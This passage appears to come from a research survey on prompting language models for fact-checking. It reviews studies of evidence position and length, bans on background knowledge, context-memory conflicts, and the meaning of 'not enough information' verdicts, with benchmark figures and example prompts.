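Accuracy generally fell as the prompts grew, but not steadily. Both Qwen3 models did worst at about 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. Accuracy also tended to be higher with the evidence at the beginning or end of the prompt than in between. Researchers had already seen this pattern in question answering and named it "lost in the middle". It was clear for Qwen2.5 7B on FEVEROUS, where accuracy at the worst prompt length was 0.69 with the evidence at the beginning, 0.52 in the middle and 0.67 at the end. The model had scored 0.62 without any evidence, so putting evidence in the middle of a long prompt could be worse than leaving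 it out.

The effect of the evidence's position depends on the length of the context. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 0.82 on FEVEROUS at 2,048 tokens wherever the evidence appeared, but 0.64 at about 8,000 tokens with the evidence 70% of the way through. Qwen3 32B varied less, scoring between 0.70 and 0.84 on FEVEROUS across lengths and positions. Its lowest score came with the evidence at the end, which does not fit the usual pattern.

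In tests by Bernardelle and colleagues, Qwen3 32B did worse on HOVER and ClimateFEVER when the evidence was placed 80% of the way through the text than when it saw the claim alone. With the evidence, it scored at most 0.57 on HOVER and 0.77 on ClimateFEVER, compared with 0.64 and 0.82 without it. Bernardelle and colleagues conclude that the model always gained from the evidence, but they base this on averages over the three test sets.

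Forcing the models to choose between two verdicts may explain some of these losses. In the same position, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B scored between 0.33 and 0.47 on ClimateFEVER, and always giving the rarer of the two verdicts would score about 0.28. The models seem to have defaulted to one verdict when they failed to use the evidence. If the prompt had allowed NEI, they might have chosen that instead, which would still have been wrong but less harmful to a reader.

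The effect of position could also have lowered some of the scores on JSFactCheckBench. Niwa and colleagues centred the 6,000-character extract on the deciding passage, so the passage was usually in the middle of the text. The task might have been easier if the text had opened with that passage.

### Supplying more search results

A search program returns text on the same topic as the claim, so irrelevant text is harder to recognise than an article about llamas would be for a claim about the climate. But the search results may also contain evidence that a shorter extract would have left out.

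Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, gave two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, either 256 or 2,048 tokens of search results. The models got credit only if their verdict was right and the evidence they submitted met the test set's requirements. With the longer search results, Qwen3's score rose from 19.9 to 33.6 out of 100 on FEVEROUS but fell from 48.6 to 46.7 on FEVER. Llama's score also rose on FEVEROUS and fell on FEVER.

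The difference probably comes from how much the short extract left out. A 256-token extract contained about 5% of the material that the search had found for a FEVEROUS claim and about 30% for a FEVER claim. A 2,048-token extract contained 44% and 100%, respectively. FEVEROUS claims can depend on long tables, so a short extract often omits something essential. Part of the gain on FEVEROUS came from the more complete evidence that the longer extract let the program submit, rather than from better verdicts.

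More results can also lead a model to a verdict that the evidence does not justify. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, to check the same claims against small and large collections of text. In both cases, a search program put at most eight passages in the prompt. The small collections held about 50 passages that annotators had marked as evidence for one claim or another. The large one held all of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages.

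Accuracy on FEVER claims dropped from 81% to 62%, and on FEVER 2.0, a later set with deliberately difficult claims, from 74% to 57%. Almost all of the loss was on NEI claims:

| Gold label | Right with the small collection | Right with all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER, Supported or Refuted | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| FEVER, NEI | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |
| FEVER 2.0, Supported or Refuted | 44 of 62 | 45 of 62 |
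| FEVER 2.0, NEI | 25 of 31 | 8 of 31 |

For most of the NEI claims, the small collections contained nothing on the subject, so NEI was an easy answer. Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and when the prompt included passages from them, the model usually answered Supported or Refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those passages settled a claim, in which case the gold label would be wrong.

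Better search would not have prevented most of the errors with the small collections. The researchers also tested the system on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Across all three test sets, the system made 62 errors on claims with annotated evidence, and in 56 of them the prompt contained all of that evidence. In at most ten of those 56 cases, a rule in the surrounding program had overridden a correct verdict from the model. In most of the others, the model misjudged the evidence.

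### Choosing and ordering the evidence

A prompt writer who knows which passage settles a claim should supply that passage, with enough surrounding text to show what it refers to, and leave out the rest of the page. Even the commercial models did worse with a full page than with the passage alone. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The models benefited less from evidence inside a text as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, but two of them kept nearly the full benefit at every length when the evidence was supplied in compact form.

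Usually a search program supplies the evidence, and nobody knows in advance which passage will decide the claim. Short extracts from several pages are a reasonable compromise if they are long enough for the kind of claim being checked. A claim about a table, for example, may need the whole table. A small model should get fewer pages than a strong one. Adding pages to try to settle a doubtful claim is risky, because passages on the same topic can turn a correct "not enough information" verdict into a wrong Supported or Refuted.

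The extracts most likely to settle the claim should come first or last, without long instructions or background material around them. The October 2026 templates place the evidence near the end of the prompt, just before the claim, which suits most of the models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested.

Newer and stronger models are less sensitive to the order of the evidence, but it can still change their answers. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, asked 18 models questions with the same evidence in six different orders, and counted how often at least one order led to a different answer. Reordering passages did so for 13% of the questions with Gemini-Pro 3.1, 23% with ChatGPT 5.5 and 24% with Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 72% for the smallest Qwen model. The prompts told the models to read every piece of evidence before answering, but this did not eliminate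 the effect.

These figures probably overstate the effect on verdicts. The models answered in their own words, so a slightly different wording could count as a different answer, which cannot happen with three fixed labels. The figures also include variation between runs of the same prompt, which Paruchuri and colleagues measured only for the Gemini models. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated 293 identical requests, Qwen 3.5 9B changed 20 of its verdicts.

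If several calls per claim are practical, the prompt writer can make use of the way verdicts change with passage order. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave a small Qwen model 300 claims from AVeriTeC, with the evidence for each mixed with passages written for other claims. The model gave 186 correct verdicts when it read each claim's passages once, and 196 when it read them five times in different orders and the majority verdict was used. The gain is small for five times as many calls, and its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points. But all five verdicts matched on only 200 claims, and a person could check the other 100 first.

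## Forbidding background knowledge

A model can answer from memory even when its prompt contains the deciding passage. The evidence-only rule is meant to prevent this by banning background knowledge. Niwa and colleagues word the ban in the October 2026 templates as "Do not rely on outside knowledge beyond it", where "it" is the evidence text.

A model forbidden to use background knowledge should judge the claim like a reader who understands the language but has never heard of the people, places or events in it. Such a reader can go only by the evidence provided, including its mistakes and gaps. Prompts rarely specify how little this reader knows, though the verdict can depend on it.

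### One claim and four texts

The table gives the verdict on the true claim "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" for each of four texts under a strict ban on outside facts, under a ban that exempts common knowledge, and without a ban.

| Evidence | Strict ban | Common knowledge allowed | No ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| "Marie Curie was born in what is now Poland's capital." | NEI | Supported | Supported |
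| "Marie Curie was born in Poland." | NEI | NEI | Supported |
| "Marie Curie was born in Paris." | Refuted | Refuted | Supported or Refuted |

The text about Poland's capital settles the claim only if the reader knows that the capital is Warsaw. This fact is common knowledge but isn't in the text, so the two bans lead to different verdicts.

The text that mentions only Poland doesn't settle whether Curie was born in Warsaw, even with common knowledge, because she could have been born in Kraków. A model that isn't forbidden to use background knowledge can still answer Supported, since it has probably learned where she was born. A user who opened the source to check that verdict would find nothing about Warsaw.

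The text about Paris is false and contradicts the model's background knowledge. Under either ban, the verdict must be Refuted. Without a ban, the verdict depends on whether the model relies on the text or on its background knowledge.

### Knowledge that a prompt cannot ban

Even under the strict ban, a model needs some background knowledge. To answer Refuted on the Paris text, it has to know that Paris and Warsaw are different cities, rather than two names for one city like Bombay and Mumbai. It also has to know that a person is born in only one place. Arithmetic is just as hard to exclude. A text that gives Curie's dates as 1867 and 1934 supports the claim that she lived past sixty, although it doesn't give her age.

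A model needs word meanings, arithmetic and ordinary inference to read the evidence, so a ban on background knowledge has to allow them. Some prompts seem to forbid them anyway. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models not to "make assumptions beyond what is explicitly stated", which taken literally rules out even subtraction. They also accept that reasoning about a passage may draw indirectly on what a model has learned.

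Failing to state which background knowledge is allowed also affects scores. FEVER, for example, distinguishes common sense from knowledge of the world but does not make clear whether annotators could use the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital. If the annotators and the checker decide differently, the checker loses a point even if it read the evidence correctly.

A more explicit rule might read: "You may use word meanings, arithmetic and facts that almost every adult knows, such as the capital of a large country. Do not use anything you know about the people or events in the claim." This still leaves doubtful cases, because fewer adults know the capital of Burkina Faso than the capital of Poland, but a language model can name both. Alternatively, the prompt can keep the strict ban and ask the model to name any missing fact that would have settled the claim. The user can then decide whether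 a fact such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" needs a source.

Allowing common knowledge also makes the task harder, because the model must combine that knowledge with a text that may contradict its memory. If the evidence wrongly says that Curie was born in Paris, the claim that she was born in France should be Supported, since Paris is in France. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested models on problems that mix a counterfactual premise with remembered facts, and the models often reasoned from memory alone.

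### The case for the ban

The argument for the ban has three premises:

1. A user should be able to trace a verdict to a source.
2. A model's memory can be out of date or wrong.
3. A test of reading should not reward recall.

Traceability matters because people act on verdicts. An editor who sees the verdict Refuted can open the cited page and check whether it contradicts the claim, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory. But if the page is false, a checker that follows the ban will refute a true claim, as with the text about Paris. Sun, Bai and Dredze add that a model that follows any text blindly is easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in the text.

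When the prompt doesn't forbid background knowledge, that knowledge gives models some protection against false evidence, but not much. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence, then showed them evidence that GPT-4o had altered to support the wrong verdict. The prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge alongside the evidence, and the only verdicts were Supported and Refuted. Among the claims that each model had judged correctly every time without evidence, Llama 3 8B kept its correct verdict on 30%, GPT-4o-mini on 40% and DeepSeek-V3 on 72%.

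When a model's background knowledge overrides a false page, the user gets a verdict that disagrees with its source and cannot tell why. If the model follows the page instead, the error can be traced to the page and is easier to find and correct. This argument for forbidding background knowledge assumes that somebody looks at the page. A fully automatic system needs a way to assess sources before their text reaches the checker.

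One argument for forbidding background knowledge is that a model's memory can be out of date. In an early experiment, GPT-3.5 was given a text saying that Elon Musk was the chief executive of Twitter, but it answered that it was Jack Dorsey, who held the post when its training data ended. The objection is that the ban also discards correct knowledge. Even if a model has learned exactly where Curie was born, it must answer "not enough information" when the text mentions only Poland.

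The results of Sun, Shang and colleagues support forbidding background knowledge, because they suggest that the seven models weighed evidence against memory poorly. When a model had been wrong every time without evidence, accurate evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of its verdicts, less than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible verdicts.

The same researchers collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, too recent for the models to have learned, and kept those that the models got wrong without evidence. With accurate evidence in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected 74% of the claims and Phi-4 rejected 75%. Llama 3 8B rejected only 3%, but this may not mean that it used the evidence well. Because every claim was true, a model that tends to answer Supported whenever it sees a text would do equally well.

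Sun, Shang and colleagues also wrote a program that chooses between memory and evidence. It asks for the verdict five times with the evidence and five times without, and records the probability p that the model assigns to "True" each time. It then measures how much the five probabilities disagree, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

JSD = H(mean of p) − mean of H(p)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

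H is the uncertainty of a single answer, from 0 for a certain one to 1 for an even split. Five identical probabilities give a JSD of 0. Two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5, so their JSD is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The program uses the verdict with evidence unless the verdict from memory has a JSD that is lower by a margin of 0.06 to 0.08.

In a test where the evidence was false half the time, this method was 57% to 63% accurate across six models, compared with 50% for guessing. Stability is a poor guide to truth because a model can be consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini, for example, gave the same wrong verdict every time on 34% of the claims. It is simpler to keep the ban on background knowledge, run a separate closed-book prompt, and have a person review the claims where the two verdicts conflict.

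The third premise is that a score that includes remembered answers is a poor measure of how well a model would read a new contract or medical guideline, because models judge many well-known claims correctly with no evidence at all. Critics can reply that the line between reading and recall is vague, as the example of Poland's capital shows. This is a good objection to a ban that doesn't state where the line is, but it is much weaker if the prompt and the annotators' guidelines draw the same line.

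### Evidence that contradicts memory

If a text agrees with a model's background knowledge, the model gives the same answer whether or not it follows the ban on using that knowledge. Researchers therefore test whether models follow the ban by giving them texts that contradict their background knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation *context-memory conflict*. It also describes conflicts within a model's memory, where the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact. Facts that change over time, such as who runs a company, can cause both kinds of conflict.

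Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, showed that a few words in a prompt could make a large difference. They took 2,773 questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly from memory and supplied a Wikipedia passage for each, with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one of the same type. From the results they computed a memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

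Here pₒ is the share of answers that contain the original, remembered answer, and pₛ is the share that contain the substitute from the passage. A model that always follows the passage has a ratio of 0.

| Prompt | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% |
| Question ends with "based on the given text" | 16.6% |
| Passage presented as somebody's opinion | 11.0% |
| Opinion format plus an instruction | 9.1% |
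| The same, with solved examples that contain false facts | 3.0% |

In the opinion format, the prompt attributes the passage to a man called Bob and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The idea is that a question about what somebody thinks cannot be answered from general knowledge. Adding ordinary solved examples to the plain prompt had the opposite effect, raising the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3%, perhaps because their passages agreed with the facts, so the model could match the examples without reading. *Know Or Not* (2025), a software library for testing whether models stay within a supplied set of facts, includes a version of the opinion prompt. The equivalent for a fact checker is to ask whether the claim is true according to the text, rather than whether it is true.

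Zhou and colleagues also tested the prompts on 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, with "I don't know" among the choices. The supplied articles did not contain the answer to 50 of them. On these unanswerable questions, GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt, 65.3% with "based on the given text" and 87.8% with the opinion format and an instruction. It still got every answerable question right with all the prompts. A small Llama 2 improved only from 14.3% to 36.7% on the unanswerable questions, and the opinion format did not help the smallest GPT models.

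Swapping one name in a passage can leave clues that something is wrong. In one such passage, a singer called Bosco headlines the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show and performs songs from "her most recent studio album Joanne", which is by Lady Gaga. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" until the prompt used the opinion format. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such clues explain why earlier studies disagreed. Models kept their remembered answers about 47% of the time in a study that swapped names, but followed the text about 96% of the time in one that used fluently written false passages.

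Jeripity Venkata's own experiments used more recent models. Each prompt contained a question, such as who directed a certain film, and a one-sentence document that confidently gave a false answer. One version included an instruction to answer "based ONLY" on the document and not to use prior knowledge. Another included an instruction for the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. A third had no instruction. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer.

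| Model | No instruction | Document only | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 100% | 51% |

The 100% figures may be slightly too high, since a note elsewhere in the paper gives the rates only as at least 91%. Even so, all five models followed the ban almost completely. Most of them also followed the document without any instruction, so the ban could change little for them. DeepSeek and Llama were less reliable at ignoring the document than at ignoring their memory.

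The models followed the document less often if they had already answered the question from memory earlier in the conversation. GPT-5.5 then followed it 84% of the time, Claude 85% and DeepSeek only 53%. Well-known facts were the hardest to override. GPT-5.5 gave up its earlier answer for 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of famous ones. Asking for a closed-book verdict and a verdict on the evidence in separate conversations would keep the first from affecting the second.

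These questions came with a one-sentence document, which is easy to read. Sun, Bai and Dredze used longer passages and found that models were much less likely to follow an instruction to answer only from the passage. They first identified questions on which a model consistently chose one of two documented answers. The model then received the instruction, read a passage and chose among four options. Some passages supported the model's usual answer, some contradicted it plausibly, and others contradicted it absurdly, for instance by attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party.

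All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their background knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.8% with agreeing passages, 47.2% with plausible contradictions and 42.6% with absurd ones.

Part of this gap has causes other than models ignoring the ban. When a passage agrees with a model's memory, the model can misread the passage and still pick the right answer. Memory doesn't help in this way when the passage contradicts it. GPT-5.2 may also have treated an answer about a dance party as one the user could not have wanted. The two studies are compatible if models follow the ban when a text states the answer outright, but do so less reliably when they have to interpret the text or when it seems absurd.

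Stronger wording doesn't seem to help. Sun, Bai and Dredze gave two small models, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B, instructions that ranged from "Try to answer based on" to "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". In the task that restricted models to the passage, Mistral scored 57.8 on plausible contradictions with the weakest wording and 53.9 with the strongest. OLMo's average over all tasks fell from 45.2 to 30.8. The paper reports that models scored higher on agreeing passages than on contradicting ones at every strength, but its detailed scores for Mistral in this task show the opposite, so the test is weak evidence about whether models obey the instruction. Repeating the passage several times in the prompt did make models follow it more often.

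A model can also ignore the rule against background knowledge when it grades other models' answers, a task close to fact checking. In one case, GPT-4o had to decide whether an answer matched a reference answer, which said that people can treat a toothache at home. The answer agreed, but it followed a doctored passage and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous, which is sensible medical judgement but a mistake when the task is to compare two texts. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

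### Evidence with gaps

A model can at least take its verdict from the text when the text contradicts its memory. If the text leaves the claim open, the model has to recognize that information is missing and answer NEI, even though it may be able to produce a verdict from memory.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* tests this by having the model give a verdict and cite the sentences it relied on. The researchers then delete those sentences and ask again, repeating this up to four times. They instruct the model to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence", and it can answer NEI in every round. A model that depended on the cited sentences should switch to NEI as soon as they are gone. The share of accuracy that remains after the first deletion is a₁ / a₀, where a₀ is the model's accuracy with all the evidence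 and a₁ is its accuracy after that deletion.

On FEVER claims that the full evidence supported or refuted, much of it survived:

| Model | Accuracy with all the evidence | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |

Some of these persistent verdicts may be legitimate, because a Wikipedia page can state a fact twice and the model may have cited only one of the sentences. That is less likely after four deletions, at which point GPT-4o-mini kept 22% of its accuracy on FEVER but only 1% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. It has probably memorised more of the facts in FEVER, though Wikipedia pages may also repeat facts more often than research abstracts do. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

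The researchers removed the problem by training Llama 3.1 8B on each claim twice, once with its evidence and the correct verdict, and once without the evidence and with the verdict NEI. The model then kept only 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, while its accuracy with full evidence rose to 96%. Training only on claims with their evidence gave the same accuracy with full evidence, but the model kept 89% of it after the first deletion. That training contained no NEI examples, so the model may simply have stopped using the verdict.

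Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGROUND*, studied claims that can be supported only by combining several pieces of evidence. They took 1,625 claims from four existing collections and varied how much of the necessary evidence the model saw. The prompt asked whether a claim followed "based solely on a set of evidence", and the model could answer only that it did or did not. There was no separate NEI verdict, so a model that obeyed the instruction would answer that a claim with incomplete evidence did not follow.

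The table gives accuracy with complete evidence, then with incomplete evidence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Checker | EntailmentBank (school science) | WiCE (Wikipedia) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% / 19% | 87% / 28% | 83% / 55% | 40% / 84% |
| GPT-4o | 97% / 34% | 68% / 85% | 82% / 75% | 48% / 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% / 68% | 44% / 97% | 67% / 95% | 31% / 98% |
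| Trained inference classifier | 87% / 79% | 55% / 96% | 82% / 90% | 48% / 95% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models fill gaps in the evidence from memory. This was clearest with the school science claims, where GPT-4o accepted two-thirds of those with incomplete evidence. Irrelevant extra sentences hardly affected the results.

One of these claims was that the northern hemisphere will have the most sunlight in summer. Its complete evidence consists of three sentences:

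- The northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the earth.
- A hemisphere of the earth is a kind of place.
- A place has the most sunlight when it is in summer.

Given only the sentence that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet answered that the claim about sunlight followed. They were wrong, because the sentence doesn't mention sunlight. But the missing facts are common knowledge, and the answer would have been correct if the prompt had allowed such knowledge. The wording "based solely on a set of evidence" doesn't specify how much background knowledge is allowed. Part of the poor result on school science may therefore come from a disagreement about what counts as background knowledge, as with Poland's capital.

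The other collections concern particular people, films and companies, where common knowledge is less useful. GPT-4o correctly identified incomplete evidence in 75% to 85% of these cases. A model can also score high on incomplete evidence because it tends not to accept claims in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 98% of the MuSiQue claims with incomplete evidence, but it accepted only 31% of those with complete evidence.

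Different prompts moved GPT-4o along the same trade-off between accuracy on incomplete evidence and accuracy on complete evidence. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to check whether the evidence was relevant, complete and free of repetition before answering, its accuracy on school science claims rose from 34% to 63% with incomplete evidence but fell from 97% to 88% with complete evidence. On the Wikipedia claims, where it already noticed most gaps, the same prompt lowered its accuracy with complete evidence from 68% to 50%. An explicit check for missing information is therefore most useful with a model that too readily accepts incomplete evidence as sufficient.

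### Testing the ban alone

None of these researchers ran the same fact-checking prompt on the same claims and evidence with and without the ban on background knowledge, so it is an open question how many verdicts the ban itself changes. Niwa and colleagues kept it in every prompt that contained evidence, and Sun, Shang and colleagues left it out of theirs.

The nearest comparisons come from question answering. Adding "based on the given text" halved GPT-3.5's memorisation ratio, but that phrase only points to the text without forbidding background knowledge. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, an explicit ban raised Llama 4 Maverick from 85% to 100% and the other models by at most four points. Even this comparison is inexact, because the test without an instruction used 450 questions and the test with the ban used 100. It suggests that the ban makes little difference to strong models when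 a text plainly contradicts them. The ban may help more when the evidence is incomplete.

A direct test would take little work. A researcher could delete only the sentence about outside knowledge from a prompt like the October 2026 template, then run both versions on claims with all four kinds of evidence in the Curie example. Each version would need several runs, because models change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. The deletion would probably affect verdicts most for the texts that mention only Poland or its capital, because the model can fill in the missing information from memory.

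## What "not enough information" means

Not Enough Information (NEI) describes how a claim relates to a particular text. The claim "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" is NEI if the text gives only the bridge's length, but Supported if the text dates the opening to 19 March 1932.

A gold label of NEI therefore holds only for the text that the annotators considered. In FEVER, that text is the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages, and in JSFactCheckBench it is at most ten web pages. For *AVeriTeC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) took 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and had annotators search the web. One annotator recorded the findings as questions and answers, and another gave a verdict from these alone. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers dropped any claim on which the verdicts still differed.

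A checker that finds its own evidence may read pages that the annotators never saw. In *INFACT*, Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o, now an old model, on 500 AVeriTeC claims with a search over about 1,000 stored pages per claim. Of the 35 claims with the gold label NEI, it labelled 8 NEI, 16 Refuted, 9 Supported and 2 conflicting. Some of the 27 verdicts that differed from the gold label were errors, since the researchers saw the system treat unsupported claims as refuted. In other cases, it may have found evidence that the annotators missed. The researchers also examined 20 verdicts that had been scored as wrong, and in more than half of them they considered the gold label debatable or the system's verdict valid.

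### Cases that resemble NEI

Several other situations can also leave a user without a clear verdict, and each needs a different remedy:

| Situation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| NEI | The text gives only the bridge's length | A text that gives the opening year |
| The model does not know | There is no text, and the model never learned the year | Any reliable text |
| Nobody can check the claim | "The bridge is beautiful" | Nothing, unless somebody states a standard |
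| The claim lacks context | "It opened in 1932" | The name of the bridge |
| The evidence conflicts | One page gives 1932 and another 1933 | A reason to trust one of the pages |
| The model declines to answer | The output is a refusal with no verdict | A new attempt or another model |

In a prompt with three verdicts, NEI is the closest label for all six situations, so the prompt has to define which of them NEI covers. The closed-book prompt that Niwa and colleagues used, for example, applies the label to gaps in the model's knowledge. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, used one answer for two of the situations. They gave GPT-4 statements without evidence and asked it to answer 1 for true and 0 for false. One version of the prompt also allowed 0.5 if the model was uncertain or the statement lacked context. An answer of 0.5 could mean that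 GPT-4 did not know the facts or that nobody could tell what the statement referred to.

### Claims that cannot be checked

JSFactCheckBench has a separate label, Unevaluable, for claims that no evidence could settle. Niwa and colleagues give four kinds:

- **Comparisons without a standard**, such as the claim that the Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarships for foreign students. If the claim states a figure, such as 22.2 billion yen, annotators can check it.
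- **Conditional predictions**, such as "If such an incident really did occur, the truth will come to light."
- **Remarks by the chatbot about itself**, for instance that it cannot give details about individuals.
- **Value judgements**, such as the claim that the government should be more transparent.

A claim kept the label for claims too vague to check only if all three annotators chose it. If two chose it and the third chose "not enough information" (NEI), the gold label became NEI. The test set may therefore include NEI claims that no web page could settle.

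Schlichtkrull and colleagues removed opinions and predictions from AVeriTeC before labelling. A checker in everyday use has no such filter, and chatbot answers contain many opinions and predictions. A prompt for checking these answers needs either a fourth label for such sentences or an earlier step that removes them.

Missing context is a different problem, because somebody who knows the context can supply it. Pelrine and colleagues studied it with LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 statements that PolitiFact had checked in late 2021 and 2022. They sorted the statements into three groups:

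| Label | Meaning | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | The claim is clear, or the missing context hardly matters | "The earth is flat" | 927 |
| Hard | Important context is missing, but a checker might work it out | "Senator X is against the $15 million cut" | 581 |
| Impossible | Nobody can recover the context, or there is no claim | "The senator said the earth is flat" | 449 |

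These labels describe the statement alone, so a Possible statement can still be NEI when checked against a particular text. An Impossible one will be NEI with almost any text, since a reader can't tell whether the text is about the same senator.

People often disagree about how much context a claim needs. When Pelrine and colleagues first tried the task with only two labels, Possible and Impossible, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements. With three labels and three annotators, there were still 342 statements that one annotator labeled Possible and another Impossible. The annotators settled these by reviewing and discussing them.

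AVeriTeC's annotators added missing context to claims before anyone looked for evidence. For example, they turned "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" into a claim about Nigeria. Adding context is usually better than giving a "not enough information" verdict, which might lead a user to search for more evidence when the problem is the wording of the claim.

### Conflicting evidence

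When one page supports a claim and another refutes it, there is plenty of evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set of claims from chatbot answers, uses its "not enough evidence" label both for this case and for claims where all the evidence is irrelevant. AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which makes up 6.3% of its test claims, about the same share as NEI.

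The fourth verdict also covers claims that are true but misleading. One example in the guidelines is "Alice has never lost an election", with evidence that she has only run unopposed. The evidence does not conflict, and a checker with three verdicts should answer Supported. Anyone who reduces AVeriTeC to three verdicts by counting the fourth as NEI will mark that correct answer wrong. In the test by Rothermel and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the fourth verdict to only 10 of the 38 claims that should have received it. Of the rest, it labelled 19 Refuted, 9 Supported and none NEI.

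Some conflicts in the evidence disappear once the claim is more specific. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes-or-no questions from a search engine into about 11,000 claims, a collection now known as AmbiFC. Annotators judged each section of a Wikipedia page separately. For the claim that the legal drinking age is 18, a section about the United Kingdom supports it and a section about the United States refutes it. Both sections are accurate, and they conflict only because the claim doesn't name a country. In 15% of cases, a claim had both supporting and refuting sections.

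AmbiFC has no separate verdict for such claims. It keeps one label per section, so a user can see which text leads to which verdict. The annotators disagreed mostly about whether a section settled the claim. They split between support and neutral on 20,366 sections and between refutation and neutral on 10,778, but between support and refutation on only 6,248.

A prompt that offers a verdict for conflicting evidence should reserve it for conflicts that the evidence doesn't resolve. In a prompt by Pavlíček and colleagues, the verdict applies only when the evidence both supports and refutes part of the claim and "nothing resolves it". If one page corrects an error in another, for example, the model can still choose Supported or Refuted.

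### When the model gives no verdict

A model may also decline to give a verdict. When Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score 1,267 statements from LIAR, an older PolitiFact collection, it gave no usable score for 69. One of the researchers judged all 69 impossible to evaluate without more context. Many were headings that made no claim, such as "On banning earmarks". But one statement, that new light bulbs will cost about six times as much as current ones, looks checkable.

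On LIAR-New, GPT-4 refused only once, even though 449 of the statements were labeled Impossible, so a refusal is an unreliable sign that a claim can't be checked. The researchers replaced refusals with random labels to make their scores comparable with earlier work. A deployed checker should record refusals separately, because counting them as NEI would suggest that the model had read the evidence and found it insufficient.

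The software around a model can also produce an NEI verdict, as when a validation rule replaced the model's verdict in the system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested. A user who sees only the final label can't tell whether it came from the model or the rule.

### When the evidence is silent

A text that doesn't mention what a claim asserts usually neither supports nor refutes the claim, but a model may treat the omission as a refutation. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) wrote a rule against this in *LLMpedia*. They had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then used a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to check claims from samples of the articles against Wikipedia and other approved sites.

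If the evidence doesn't mention something, the prompt requires the verdict "insufficient", its label for "not enough information" (NEI). The verdict must "NEVER" be "refuted" in that case, because Refuted requires an explicit statement that contradicts the claim. The prompt includes three solved examples, so it isn't zero-shot. In one, the claim is that a school was founded in 1920. The claim is Refuted if the evidence gives 1850 as the founding year, but NEI if the evidence mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes.

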